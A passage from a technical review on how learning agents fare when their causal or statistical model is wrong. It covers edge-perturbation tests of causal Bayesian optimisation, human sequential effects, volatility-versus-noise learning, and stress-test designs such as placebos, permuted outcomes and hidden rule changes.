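In the survey's test, added, deleted and reversed arrows worsened scores at nearly the same rate, which doesn't seem to fit the claim that extra arrows are less harmful. AgentCBO's study only deleted arrows, so its results can't show whether the claim is right. Several features of the survey's test could explain the near-equal rates even if the theory is correct.

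The rates for all three errors use the same correct-graph scores as a baseline, and many of the wrong-graph scores are also the same across errors. In at least 20 of the 48 combinations of method and environment, the GAP score after 100 trials is identical for all three errors, and six of these scores are zero. Counting how many scores got worse also gives a slight drop the same weight as a large one, so the losses could differ greatly even when the counts are equal.

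The runs also lasted only 100 trials, which might be too few to show an advantage that appears only once the agent has learned that an arrow has no strength. A missing arrow harms these methods less than it harms an agent that must calculate every effect from its graph, because CBO can correct a wrong prior for any candidate it tries.

Which arrow is wrong may matter more than the type of error. In at least four of the survey's environments, the deleted arrow pointed into a variable that the method could set. Setting that variable cuts the arrow anyway, so deleting it from the graph affects the prediction only indirectly, for example by hiding a common cause in the passive data. Wei and colleagues looked for arrows that lie between an intervention and the outcome and found large losses.

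On ToyGraph, a chain of three variables, the usual ranking can reverse. The survey tests three errors: deleting the arrow X → Z, reversing it, and adding an arrow X → Y. With the deletion or reversal, Z is the only variable that affects Y, so the optimiser should still set Z directly. Only the added arrow gives it a reason to search over X and Z together. As expected, cCBO's GAP score after 100 trials was 0.826 with the deleted arrow, 0.826 with the reversed one and only 0.567 with the added one. CoCaBO, however, did best with the added arrow, scoring 0.682 against 0.335 and 0.279, so the effect of an error depends on the method as well as the arrow.

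## What happens when the assumed structure is absent or there is only noise?

An agent with an extra arrow in its causal graph can usually learn from data that the arrow's strength is zero. In principle, an agent that expects its environment to change can also learn that nothing changes, and one that expects tasks to resemble each other can learn that they don't. But this may take an enormous amount of data, because chance patterns in random events look like weak structure. If all the agent's models contain the structure, it will never learn that the structure is absent. If its actions don't affect its reward, comparing its reward with that of other agents won't reveal the mistake.

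### Expecting change where there is none

An agent that wants to know how often a coin lands heads can average all its tosses. If it thinks the coin may change, it should give recent tosses more weight, for example with the rule

new estimate = old estimate + η × (toss − old estimate),

where heads counts as 1, tails counts as 0, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, each toss has 90% of the weight of the one after it.

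Suppose the coin is fair and never changes. After n tosses, the average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 0.016 after 1,000 tosses and keeps shrinking. The standard deviation of the weighted estimate levels off at

0.5 × √(η/(2 − η)) ≈ 0.115

and stays there forever, which is no better than an average of 19 tosses. In return, the agent can react quickly. If the coin did change, the weighted estimate would cover half the distance to the new probability in about seven tosses, whereas an average of 1,000 tosses would need another 1,000.

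People seem to make a similar trade. In a common reaction-time task, they see one of two stimuli, such as a small or a large letter O, and press the matching button. The order is random, but people respond faster and more accurately when a stimulus continues a run of repetitions or alternations than when it breaks one. In *Sequential effects*, Yu and Cohen explain this with a Bayesian agent that expects the sequence's statistics to change.

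The agent predicts whether the next stimulus will repeat the last one. It believes that the probability of a repetition stays the same from one trial to the next with probability α, and otherwise takes a new random value. Yu and Cohen show that its prediction P approximately follows

next P = ½(1 − α) + ⅓αx + ⅔αP,

where x is 1 if the latest stimulus was a repetition and 0 if it was an alternation. They estimate from six people's responses that α is 0.77, so these people behaved as if the probability changed about once every four trials.

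With this α, four repetitions in a row raise the prediction from 0.5 to about 0.75, and a long run of alternations lowers it to about 0.24, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout. The prediction never settles, and the agent loses about 0.05 nats of log-likelihood per trial as a result. This is more than twice the loss of the agent that became certain a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time.

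Yu and Cohen compare this with an agent that believes the probability is unknown but fixed. That agent would gradually learn that the sequence is random, so runs should affect it much less in the second half of a session than in the first. In the human data, the effect was equally strong in both halves.

The effect also increases errors. In Yu and Cohen's account of a single response, evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds, and an expectation moves the starting point closer to one of them. Suppose someone with no expectation makes errors on 10% of trials. If she wrongly gives a repetition a probability of 75% and keeps the same thresholds, she will make errors on 2.5% of repetitions and 32.5% of alternations. Since repetitions and alternations are equally common, her overall error rate rises to 17.5%. Her faster and slower responses roughly cancel out.

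An agent could instead learn α from the data. A random sequence corresponds to α = 0, where the probability changes on every trial and past trials don't help predict the next one. When Yu and Cohen simulated an agent that adjusted α after each trial, it took on the order of 50,000 trials to reach this value. A person who does several hundred trials in an experiment has little chance of discovering that there is no pattern.

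Even in a simpler problem, evidence for structure accumulates much faster than evidence for its absence. Consider an agent that starts with even odds between a fair coin and one whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After 1,000 tosses, exactly 500 heads would make the odds only about 25 to 1 that the coin is fair, while 600 heads would make them about 20 million to 1 that it isn't.

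People's responses to runs don't prove that they expect change. *Resource-Rational Account of Sequential Effects in Human Prediction* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and Azeredo da Silveira, 2022) attributes these responses to limited mental resources. According to eLife's assessment, new experimental data favour a model in which more precise beliefs take more mental effort. An agent like that might follow chance runs even if it didn't believe anything was changing.

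### Mistaking noise for change

A surprising outcome can mean that the environment has changed or that this particular outcome was noisy. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, study an agent that has to work out which. It tracks a hidden reward rate that moves a little on every trial. The variance of these movements is the volatility, v. Each outcome the agent sees equals the hidden rate plus noise, and the variance of that noise is the stochasticity, s. If the agent knows both, its best learning rate is

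(w + v) / (w + v + s),

where w is the variance of its remaining uncertainty about the hidden rate. Volatility therefore calls for faster learning and stochasticity for slower learning.

Movement of the hidden rate (with variance v) and noise (with variance s) both make outcomes more variable. The change from one outcome to the next has variance v + 2s, which is 6.5 whether v = 0.5 and s = 3 or v = 4.5 and s = 1. The agent can tell these two cases apart from later outcomes, because noise on one trial doesn't carry over to the next, while a movement of the hidden rate does. On average, the next change reverses 46% of the last one in the first case but only 15% in the second. An agent that tries to learn v and s can use this difference, which Piray and Daw describe in terms of the correlation between successive outcomes.

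Piray and Daw then disabled one part of the agent at a time by holding either stochasticity or volatility constant. The agent attributed the variance it could no longer explain to the other source, so it adjusted its learning rate in the wrong direction. The table illustrates this with values from their simulations, assuming that the agent settles on the best-fitting value of the quantity that isn't held constant.

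| True environment | Correct learning rate | Agent that holds s at 1 | Agent that holds v at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.5, s = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| v = 0.5, s = 3 (more noise) | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| v = 1.5, s = 1 (more change) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

When the noise increases, the agent that holds s at 1 learns faster, although it should learn more slowly. It estimates volatility at about 2.9 when the true value is 0.5, and the mean squared error of its estimates is nearly double that of an agent using the correct learning rate.

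The same agent does even worse when nothing changes. With v = 0 and s = 3, the correct learning rate shrinks towards zero, because the agent should average everything it has seen. But because the agent holds s at 1, its best-fitting volatility is 2, which keeps its learning rate at about 0.73. It reacts to each outcome as if the environment had just changed, and more data won't correct this.

Researchers can make this mistake too. Piray and Daw point out that many studies of learning use models that estimate only volatility. If a group of patients has trouble estimating stochasticity, researchers using such a model will attribute the problem to volatility.

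Some people adjust their learning in the wrong direction. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, asked 2,532 participants to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements provided volatility, and wind provided stochasticity. On average, participants learned faster when the bird moved more and slower when there was more wind. But 349 (14%) learned faster with more wind, and 315 (12%) learned more slowly when the bird moved more. More than half of the participants were in neither of these groups, nor in the group that clearly made both adjustments correctly. Each person did only four blocks of trials, so chance may have put some people in the wrong group.

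A single observation may not be enough to distinguish noise from change. Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference*, simulated agents that track a hidden average between 0 and 100. Most observations fall near the average, with a standard deviation of 10. Occasionally the average jumps to a random new value, and the agent observes that value. Equally often, the agent sees a random outlier while the average stays where it was, and it cannot tell the two events apart until the next observation.

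The researchers ran 1,000 trials of 105,000 steps for each of three event rates and discarded the first 5,000 steps of each trial. They compared five agents, which started with different amounts of correct information:

- A "reduced Bayesian" agent knew the true rates of jumps and outliers and the true noise variance.
- An adaptive Kalman filter knew the true noise variance and learned how much the average moves.
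- The Bayesian and inverse Bayesian (BIB) agent didn't know the event rates, but it started with the true noise variance and regularly returned to it.
- Two simplified versions of the BIB agent also started with the true noise variance.

After a large error, the BIB agent prepares a looser version of its model, with more uncertainty about both the average and the noise. It uses this version on the next step only if the new observation is less surprising under it than under a standard update. When jumps and outliers each occurred on 1% of steps, the agent used the looser version 66% of the time after a jump and 12% after an outlier. The adaptive Kalman filter also learned to respond differently to the two events, but even at its fastest setting the difference peaked after four steps instead of one.

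The reduced Bayesian agent adapted to jumps better than the BIB agent and had a lower overall error at every event rate, but it was less stable after outliers. When the reduced agent sees a value far from its estimate, it considers a jump and an outlier equally likely, so it moves almost halfway to the new value. It then summarises its hypotheses as a single mean and variance. An exact Bayesian agent would keep the hypotheses separate and use the next observation to decide between them. The BIB agent's greater stability after outliers is therefore an advantage over this approximation and isn't evidence against Bayesian inference with a correct model.

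The BIB agent's results also depended on the environment. When jumps and outliers each occurred on 5% of steps, some settings of the simpler agents had a lower overall error than the BIB agent. Every agent started with the true noise variance, so the study doesn't show whether the BIB agent would mistake noise for change if it had to learn that variance.

### Expecting tasks to share structure

An agent that faces many tasks can save time by reusing what it has learned, but it may carry over something that doesn't apply. *Compositional clustering in task structure learning* (Franklin and Frank, 2018) compares two ways of reusing knowledge. Its agents search for a hidden goal in a 6 × 6 grid, with eight actions available. In each context, they have to learn where the goal is and which direction each action moves them.

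A "joint" agent sorts contexts into clusters that share both the goal and the effects of actions. An "independent" agent sorts them twice, once by goal and once by the effects of actions. Both have a prior that favours popular clusters. If an agent has seen N contexts, the probability that the next one belongs to an existing cluster with Nₖ members is

Nₖ / (N + c),

and the probability that it belongs to a new cluster is c / (N + c), where c is a constant.

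One of Franklin and Frank's simulations has two possible goals, A and B, and two possible sets of action effects, 1 and 2. Each of the four contexts has a different combination of goal and action effects. Suppose c = 1 and an agent has learned contexts A1, A2 and B1, and the fourth context is B2. After a few moves in B2, the agent recognises the action effects from A2.

The joint agent has only seen these effects together with goal A. If three actions work as they did in the second context, and each had a one in four chance of doing so under a new cluster, the odds are 64 to 1 that the goal is at A. The agent goes there and finds nothing. It has ruled out all its clusters, so it has to search the rest of the grid from scratch.

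The independent agent also tries A first, because two of the three earlier contexts had that goal, but it gives A a probability of only 1/2. When it finds nothing there, it gives B a probability of about 1/2 and checks B next. The joint agent's assumption that goals and action effects belong together slows it down in two ways: it sends the agent confidently to the wrong place and stops it from reusing what it knows about B.

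If each set of action effects always came with the same goal, the joint agent would do better, since a few moves would reveal where the goal is. Franklin and Frank find that the better approach depends on how much the action effects reveal about the goal and how noisy the observations are. The independent agent can do better even when action effects and goals are related, if the relationship is weak or hard to discover. Franklin and Frank propose an agent that learns which approach suits its environment. *Generalizing to generalize*, a later study, reports that people switch flexibly between the two approaches.

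But both agents expect something to carry over to new contexts. If an agent with c = 1 has seen 20 contexts and none of them shared anything, its prior still gives a probability of 20/21 that the next context will match an old one. This expectation gets stronger with every new context, even though it has been wrong every time. An agent that also learned c from experience could correct this expectation. Franklin and Frank cite experiments in which people look for shared structure even when doing so slows their initial learning.

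### An arrow that comes and goes

Causal structure can also appear and disappear while an agent is using it. *Trivium* (Chang, 2026) simulates an environment with three variables, where C affects both X and Y. X also directly affects Y, but only in episodes 151 to 300 of 500. The agent can intervene on variables to test its causal graph, and it keeps its evidence from one episode to the next.

Chang ran the simulation 20 times. The agent's beliefs took a median of four episodes to switch to the correct side of 50% after the arrow appeared, and a median of five after it disappeared. On average, the agent's graph was wrong in 7.8 of the 500 episodes, and the agent made no errors between changes once it had settled on the correct graph.

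Trivium also has a change detector, which adds up small deviations from what the agent expects and reopens the investigation if the total crosses a threshold. It responded to only 1 of the 40 changes. At the most sensitive setting Chang tested, it responded to 8 but also raised 46 false alarms. The agent recovered equally well without the detector because ordinary updating continued throughout. In a separate test, a detector based on squared errors caught all 20 changes in the amount of noise, so whether a detector works depends on the kind of change.

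The quick recovery may be partly due to the program keeping every belief between 0.01 and 0.99. If each update starts from the limited value, the agent never has to overturn odds of more than 99 to 1. Overturning those odds in five episodes requires evidence that shifts them by a factor of about 2.5 per episode. Without the limit, an agent that had collected equally strong evidence for 150 episodes would need about 150 more to reverse its belief.

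An agent that discarded its evidence after every episode was wrong in only 2.5 episodes on average. It had almost nothing to unlearn after a change, but it made occasional errors in stable periods, when Trivium made none. The two agents ran different numbers of experiments per episode, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

Agents that learned only from outcomes, without testing the graph, had at least one wrong arrow in every episode. In a related simulation where X never affected Y, such an agent became 98.9% certain of an effect because C made X and Y move together. An agent that intervened put the probability at 1.5%. These results measure only the agents' beliefs. Chang didn't let the agents' graphs determine actions that changed the environment, so the simulations don't show how much reward an agent would have lost because of a false arrow.

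### Why reward may not reveal the failure

If outcomes are pure noise, every action earns the same on average, so regret is zero whatever the agent does. An agent that is certain of a false theory earns as much as a graph-blind agent or one that picks actions at random. (Yu and Cohen's task is different. The order of the stimuli is random, but one button is correct on each trial, so false expectations reduce accuracy.)

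An agent plays two slot machines, A and B, that each pay 1 with probability 1/2. It has two models: either A pays with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, or the reverse. Each result multiplies or divides the odds between the models by 1.5, with equal probability, so the agent's beliefs wander at random. After 1,000 rounds, it is more than 99% certain of one of the models in nearly three-quarters of runs.

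Comparing this agent's reward with any other agent's would not reveal its mistake. The mistake shows up in its predictions, since it expects 0.6 per round from its favourite machine but receives 0.5. Researchers who shuffle outcomes to create this kind of test therefore need to measure more than reward.

The failure can also lead to wasted experiments. If an optimiser tries 20 settings once each and the outcomes are pure noise, the best result will be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or about 2.5 with 100 settings. A score based on the best outcome would show steady progress, although the chosen setting is no better than any other. If each experiment uses resources, the agent would do best to stop.

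Switching between machines can also reduce an agent's total reward. Suppose an agent sees the results of both machines in every round and always plays the one with the higher estimate. Over 1,000 rounds, it will switch about 144 times if it uses a learning rate of 0.1, but only about 19 times if it uses simple averages. If each switch reduces its reward by 0.1, it will lose about 14 with the learning rate and about 2 with simple averages.

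Some of the damage appears only when the noise ends. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds machine A starts to pay with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. One of the two-model agent's models is now true, but its beliefs may have drifted far towards the false one. If they have drifted one standard deviation in that direction, its odds are more than 300,000 to 1 in favour of B, and it needs about 158 rounds to return to even odds. With Thompson sampling, it loses about 34 in total before it settles on A, whereas a new agent with even odds would lose about 3. The agent with a learning rate of 0.1, which kept switching throughout the noise, would be playing A most of the time within about 20 rounds.

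## Which stress tests expose these failures?

An agent can do badly because of a wrong arrow in its causal graph, a change in its environment, a hard problem or bad luck, and its total reward doesn't show which. A stress test separates these causes by introducing a known fault and comparing the agent with others that differ in only one respect. Tests also need measures suited to the specific failure, because reward is uninformative when it is pure noise.

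### Change the model or change the world

A researcher can give the agent a wrong model of an unchanged environment, or change the environment and leave the model alone.

The tests of causal Bayesian optimisation took the first approach, adding, deleting or reversing one arrow in the causal graph (an edge perturbation). Since the best possible reward stays the same, a drop in reward between matched runs measures the harm from that change. A test can also introduce the error partway through a run. Wei and colleagues started their optimiser with a valid graph in a benchmark based on a prostate cancer marker, then offered it a corrupted one. In all ten matched pairs of runs, the optimiser did worse when nothing stopped it from adopting the corrupted graph.

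Changing the environment tests how the agent copes when causal structure it relies on is altered or removed. Removing an effect from the environment leaves an extra arrow in the agent's graph, whereas deleting that arrow while the effect remains leaves the graph with a missing one. If the environment changes during a run, the agent also has to outweigh evidence that was accurate when collected. The best possible reward may change too, so simply comparing rewards before and after can mislead.

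### A worked protocol

A small example shows how the two designs fit together. An environment has three switches, A, B and C, and two lamps. Lamp 1 lights with probability 0.7 if A is on and 0.3 if A is off. Lamp 2 depends on B in the same way, and C affects neither lamp. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each lit lamp. It tries each of the eight switch combinations once and then keeps the one that looks best under its model. It breaks ties at random and randomly sets any switch that has no effect in its causal graph.

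Four agents take the test:

- One has the correct graph, with arrows from A to lamp 1 and from B to lamp 2.
- One has a wrong arrow. It thinks that C controls lamp 2.
- One has a random graph of equal size, in which two different switches, drawn at random, control the lamps. The draw excludes the correct graph.
- One has no graph and judges each setting by its own single trial.

Each agent faces three worlds. One is intact. In another, the researcher disconnects B, so lamp 2 lights half the time whatever the agent does. In the last, the researcher shuffles the outcomes across rounds, so they have nothing to do with the settings. The expected payment per round, once the agent has chosen its setting, is as follows:

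| Agent | Intact | B disconnected | Outcomes permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| One wrong arrow | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Random graph of equal size | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| No graph | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| (Best possible) | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

In the intact world, an agent with the correct graph earns 1.30 per round and an agent with no graph earns 1.17, so causal knowledge is worth 0.13 per round. The agent with the graph does better because it can pool the four trials with A on, and likewise the four with A off, regardless of how the other switches were set. It then sets A correctly 87% of the time.

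The agent with a random graph earns 0.11 less than the agent with no graph, which measures the harm from false structure. The random graph simplifies the problem as much as the correct graph does, since both have one arrow per lamp, but it usually pools the wrong trials. The 0.11 figure understates the harm, because two of the five possible random graphs contain one correct arrow. An agent whose graph had both arrows wrong would earn 1.00. The agent with one wrong arrow earns 0.02 less than the agent with no graph, so in this example a half-correct graph is slightly worse than none.

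Disconnecting B leaves the agent that had the correct graph with an arrow that no longer exists in the environment. Its payment falls from 1.30 to 1.15, but the best possible payment falls further, so its shortfall halves from 0.10 to 0.05. The agent with the wrong arrow earns the same as before because it never used B.

The permuted world is a negative control, a condition in which the assumed structure cannot help. Every agent averages 1.00. If the agent with the correct graph earned clearly more than the others over many runs, the advantage would be an artefact. For example, the program might be leaking the true outcomes to that agent or allowing it more trials, and the same fault could explain some of its advantage in the intact world.

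The result depends on how the researcher permutes the outcomes. If the researcher shuffles the payoff chances between settings once, at the start, and then keeps them fixed, the agent with no graph would still earn 1.17, because it never used any relation between settings. The correct-graph agent would now pool settings that have nothing in common. This version tests what happens when the assumed structure is absent but there is still something to learn.

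### Shuffled names, placebos and random groups

Researchers have used controls like these in many settings, often with language models or other agents that are not Bayesian. The same designs also work for Bayesian agents, but may produce different results.

Wei and colleagues tested how much the language model that generates AgentCBO's graphs relies on what the variables mean. In one version, they replaced the variables' names with meaningless codes and removed the descriptions. In another, they shuffled the descriptions among the variables. Both versions matched or beat the original on five of the ten benchmarks. On seven, shuffled descriptions gave the same average result as no descriptions, to two decimal places.

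Both versions also had better averages than a version with no language model on eight of the ten benchmarks, though many of the differences are tiny. A researcher who compared AgentCBO only with the version without a language model might have credited its whole advantage to the language model's knowledge of the subject. Real descriptions did seem to help on some benchmarks. On the prostate cancer benchmark, where lower is better, the average result was 5.18 with real descriptions, 5.24 with shuffled ones and 5.31 with none.

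Any structure that shortens a search may help, whether or not it is true, so another test compares the causal structure with a random one of equal size. In *CAFE*, Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement-learning agents that combine the columns of a dataset into new inputs for a prediction program. A learned causal graph sorts the columns into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and others, and the agents choose among these groups. Causal groups outperformed randomly assigned groups of the same sizes by 5–12%, and groups based on correlation outperformed the random groups by 2–6%.

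The contents of the groups therefore mattered. But this comparison includes no agent without groups, so it can't show whether random groups are better or worse than none. It measures only the difference between the correct and random rows of the lamp table, not the last row.

Wei and colleagues added a similar control to their CompleteGraph tests, where a list of three interventions worked well only with the right pair of variables. The optimiser found a good result in 14 of 20 runs with the right pair, but in only 4 of 20 with pairs drawn at random. There are only three possible pairs, so if each run drew its own, about a third would have drawn the right one. At the 14-in-20 success rate, those runs alone would be expected to produce 4 or 5 successes.

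*REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how language-model agents learn from a record of past actions and their scores. It compares the effect of swapping scores between actions, which should change what the agent does, with the effect of placebos, which are changes a sound agent should ignore. One placebo moves each action, together with its score, to another place in the record. Another renames the actions in both the record and the menu of options. When GPT-6 Astra chose among four ways of sampling data, swapping the scores changed about 81% of its decisions, and neither placebo changed any.

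Agents that choose partly at random, as in Thompson sampling, can make different decisions in two runs under identical conditions. Xu and colleagues therefore run each condition twice. If runs of the same condition disagree on 20% of decisions and runs of different conditions disagree on 35%, they attribute the extra 15 percentage points to the change in condition.

The test was also checked on simple programs with known rules. It correctly distinguished programs that used the scores from those that only counted how often each action appeared or that depended on the order of the record. In a further blind check, however, it missed one order-dependent program because moving the records changed the program's memory but too few of its decisions. An agent that doesn't respond to a change may therefore be facing choices that are too easy to reveal the effect.

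False evidence can harm an agent's performance even after it runs its own experiments. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra read eight past results, ran three experiments and then submitted a design. Its average score on the final test was 0.62 when the past results were accurate and 0.36 when their scores had been swapped. A random search that started from the same swapped scores reached 0.44, so the agent did worse by reasoning from false evidence than it would have by choosing its experiments at random.

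A scramble can also stop an agent from using what it already knows without making the problem harder. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulates a laboratory in which language-model agents search 160,000 protein variants, each a string of four letters, for a good one. The true values for two proteins come from published data that a language model may have memorised, so the simulation renames the letters at random, separately for each position. Variants that differed by one letter before the renaming still differ by one letter afterwards.

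This preserves the pattern that makes a search possible. In one of the proteins, 46% of a working variant's neighbours also work, compared with 7% of all variants. If the researchers had shuffled the values across all variants, only about 7% of the neighbours would work, and finding one working variant would no longer help an agent find others. An agent's failure would then be no evidence of how well it searches.

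### Hidden rule changes

A researcher can test whether an agent notices a change by altering a rule without announcing it. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) do this in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, using language-model agents and a simulated device that lights up when certain objects are on it. At first the device needs two particular objects, such as A and B. After the agent has lit it three times, the rule changes. In the harder version, the device then needs C, D and E together. The agent can experiment for up to 75 steps and submit its answer at any point.

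Lighting the device for the third time changes the rule. An agent that submits its answer right afterward is always wrong because it has seen no evidence of the change, while an agent that submits before the change is always right. Neither outcome shows whether the agent can adapt, so Alderete and colleagues also report accuracy for only those runs in which the agent lit the device again after the change.

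In the harder version, they ran 50 trials with each of three agents. All three used the same language model, but one also had a structured plan for exploring, and another had both the plan and a monitor that looked for rule changes:

| Agent | Correct in all runs | Correct in runs with evidence of the change | Runs caught in the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70% | 73% | 14% |
| With a plan | 68% | 94% | 28% |
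| With a plan and a monitor | 90% | 95% | 6% |

The plan helped agents find the new rule but also led more of them into the trap, so it looks useless if judged only by overall accuracy.

The adjusted measure also has a weakness, because each agent's behaviour determines which of its runs count, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways. Alderete and colleagues also adopted the measure only after discovering the trap in their early results. A cleaner design would run every agent for a fixed number of steps after the change.

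The timing also determines what the test measures. When the rule changed after five successes instead of three, most agents had already submitted an answer, so the test mainly measured how long they explored. The type of change matters too, since neither the plan nor the monitor improved accuracy when the rule stayed the same but the device worked only 70% of the time.

### How severe, and which errors?

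A severity sweep repeats a test with larger and larger faults. In the lamp example, the agent's reward is 1.30 when its graph has no wrong arrows, 1.15 when one arrow is wrong and 1.00 when both are. An agent with no graph gets 1.17, so the graph is worth using only if both arrows are right. A single comparison with a correct graph can't locate this kind of break-even point, but a sweep can.

Malarkkan and colleagues present something like a sweep, sorting results by the number of arrow changes needed to turn the learned graph into the true one. Average performance was 0.798 with at most two errors and 0.728 with more than eight, which was still 2.4% better than with random groups. But these errors arose when a program learned the graphs from data. Datasets that make it hard to learn a graph may also make prediction hard, so the graph errors may not explain the whole decline. The reported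 percentages imply the same random-group score, about 0.71, at every level of error. If that score is a single average, comparing against it doesn't correct for differences in difficulty between datasets. Adding errors to the graph for one fixed dataset would avoid this problem.

Counting wrong arrows is also a crude measure of severity, because some arrows never affect a decision. Wei and colleagues call a change to the graph "routing-critical" if it alters the list of candidate interventions or moves a prior prediction by more than a chosen tolerance. A researcher can check this before running any trials and then measure severity by how far the predictions move.

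Testing with random errors estimates the average loss, while testing with deliberately harmful errors estimates the worst loss. Suppose a graph has 20 arrows, and deleting one of them reduces reward by 10 units while deleting any other has no effect. A random deletion reduces reward by 0.5 units on average, but the worst deletion reduces it by 10. A test that made 20 independent random deletions would have a 36% chance of missing the important arrow. The average is useful for predicting the loss from ordinary mistakes if those mistakes are equally likely to affect any arrow. The worst case matters more if someone might tamper with the graph, or if a single large loss is unacceptable.

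For small graphs, a researcher can test every error individually. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, and each pair can be wrong in two ways, which gives 380 single errors before excluding graphs with loops. Two errors can be combined in 71,820 ways, so finding the worst combination soon requires a search instead of a test of every case.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for a system's failures by training a second program to cause them. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated ship whose collision-avoidance system is not a Bayesian learner. A reinforcement-learning program steers other ships and learns to cause a collision. Its reward discourages abrupt changes of course, because a collision that requires absurd manoeuvres is weak evidence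 about safety at sea.

Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three aims of stress testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. These aims can lead to very different answers, as in the lamp example. Suppose the correct-graph agent fails if lamp 1 lights more often with A off than with A on during the trials, because the agent then turns A off. Call a result unlucky if the lamp stays dark with A on or lights with A off. Each result is unlucky with probability 0.3, and the agent fails if at least five of the eight results are unlucky.

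- A search for any failure might return the sequence in which all eight results are unlucky, which has a probability of about 1 in 15,000.
- The most likely failures are sequences with exactly five unlucky results. Each has a probability of about 1 in 1,200.
- The total probability of failure, adding up all such sequences, is 5.8%.

For a learning agent, the second program could choose when a mechanism changes, which effect disappears or how noisy the outcomes are. It would need a limit on how unlikely these events may be, since a long enough run of bad luck would mislead any learner. The researcher could then replay each failure with an agent that has the correct causal graph. If that agent fails too, the wrong graph probably didn't cause the failure. Even if the search finds no failures, the agent may still fail in other conditions, because the search covers only part of what could happen.

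### Matching measures to failures

Different failures call for different measures:

| Failure | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong arrow leads to worse actions | Edge perturbation | Regret |
| A belief is false but reward looks normal | Any, including permuted outcomes | Calibration for each action |
| The agent adapts slowly to a change | Hidden rule change | Recovery time |
| The agent searches for structure that isn't there | Permuted outcomes, with the option to stop | Experiments wasted |

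Regret should be measured against the best action in the agent's current environment. Otherwise, disconnecting B in the lamp example would seem to hurt the agent even though it came closer to the best possible result.

Calibration compares the probabilities that an agent assigns with how often the events occur. The researcher needs to check it separately for each action. The dieter's forecasts of good health were right on average, but they were 0.3 too high with the supplement and 0.1 too low without it. Since she takes it in a quarter of periods, the average size of her errors is

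1/4 × 0.3 + 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.15.

Even checking each action the agent takes will miss false beliefs about actions it never takes, such as the tribe's belief about skipping its ritual. In a simulation, the researcher can ask the agent to predict the result of such an action, then try the action in a copy of the environment.

Researchers need to define recovery time in advance, for example as the number of rounds until the agent takes the new best action in 18 of the next 20 rounds. Some runs may never recover, and leaving them out would make a poor agent look quick, so it is better to report the share of all runs that recovered within each number of rounds. An agent can also recover quickly by reacting to every surprise, so the test also needs an environment that doesn't change, where researchers can count false alarms.

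Wasted experiments are easiest to count when outcomes are permuted, because they are the ones the agent runs after an otherwise identical agent, whose models allow for pure noise, would have stopped. When there is something to find, waste is harder to define because repeating an experiment can be worthwhile. Karim and Keon gave each agent 60 noisy measurements and split its shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best variant that exists and the best one the agent measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it finally chose.

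On an artificial test problem, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both ended about 1 unit short of the best possible value of 8.76, but for different reasons. DeepSeek used 91% of its measurements to re-test variants, and nearly all of its shortfall was exploration loss. Gemini used only 14% of its measurements for re-testing and lost 0.38 by choosing the wrong variant from those it had measured, compared with 0.23 for a simple fixed strategy.

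The right amount of re-testing depends on the problem. The best fixed strategy used about 23% of its measurements for re-tests on the artificial problem but at most 1% on the two real proteins. Karim and Keon also ran a version without noise, where repeating a measurement gives no new information. The three models that had re-tested most, including DeepSeek, still used between half and nearly all of their measurements for re-tests, so noise alone can't explain the re-testing.

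## Can an agent detect or guard against its own wrong model?

Unlike a researcher who designs a stress test, an agent in use doesn't know in advance what fault its model has. It has only its own models and data, so it has to detect the fault from those or act in a way that limits the damage. Some proposed protections give the agent more models or let it replace the one it has. Others keep the models but make the agent slower to become confident in them, or more cautious when they fit the data poorly.

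### Adding more models

An agent that doubts its causal graph can spread its prior over many graphs and use data to decide between them. There are 25 possible graphs of three variables, 29,281 of five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ of ten. Spreading the prior this widely adds little prediction loss. With a uniform prior, the bound from Demski and Garrabrant limits the agent's lifetime loss relative to the true graph to log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits, for three variables and to about 62 bits for ten. Computation is the bigger problem, because no agent can update 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs one by one, so practical methods have to approximate.

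Wei and colleagues tested one such method, Causal Entropy Optimization (CEO), which keeps a posterior over graphs and chooses experiments partly for what they reveal about the graph. CEO's average result was better than that of plain Bayesian optimisation, which uses no graph, on seven of ten benchmarks, but worse than that of causal Bayesian optimisation with the correct graph on eight. On one benchmark, where lower is better, CEO ended at 65.28, compared with 0.22 for causal Bayesian optimisation with the correct graph and 0.34 for plain Bayesian optimisation. CEO's 20 runs on that benchmark differed very little, which suggests a systematic fault rather than bad luck, but the comparison doesn't show whether the posterior over graphs caused it.

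Results for non-Bayesian agents give an idea of what learning the graph costs in theory. Yan and Tajer (2024), in *Linear Causal Bandits*, study linear models in which the agent knows neither the arrows nor their strengths. Their algorithm first intervenes on each variable separately and records which other averages move, which shows what lies downstream. A regression then picks out each variable's direct causes, and the agent uses the resulting graph to search for the best combination of interventions. Ignoring logarithms, regret after T rounds is at most of order

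(κd)^(L − 1/2) × √T,

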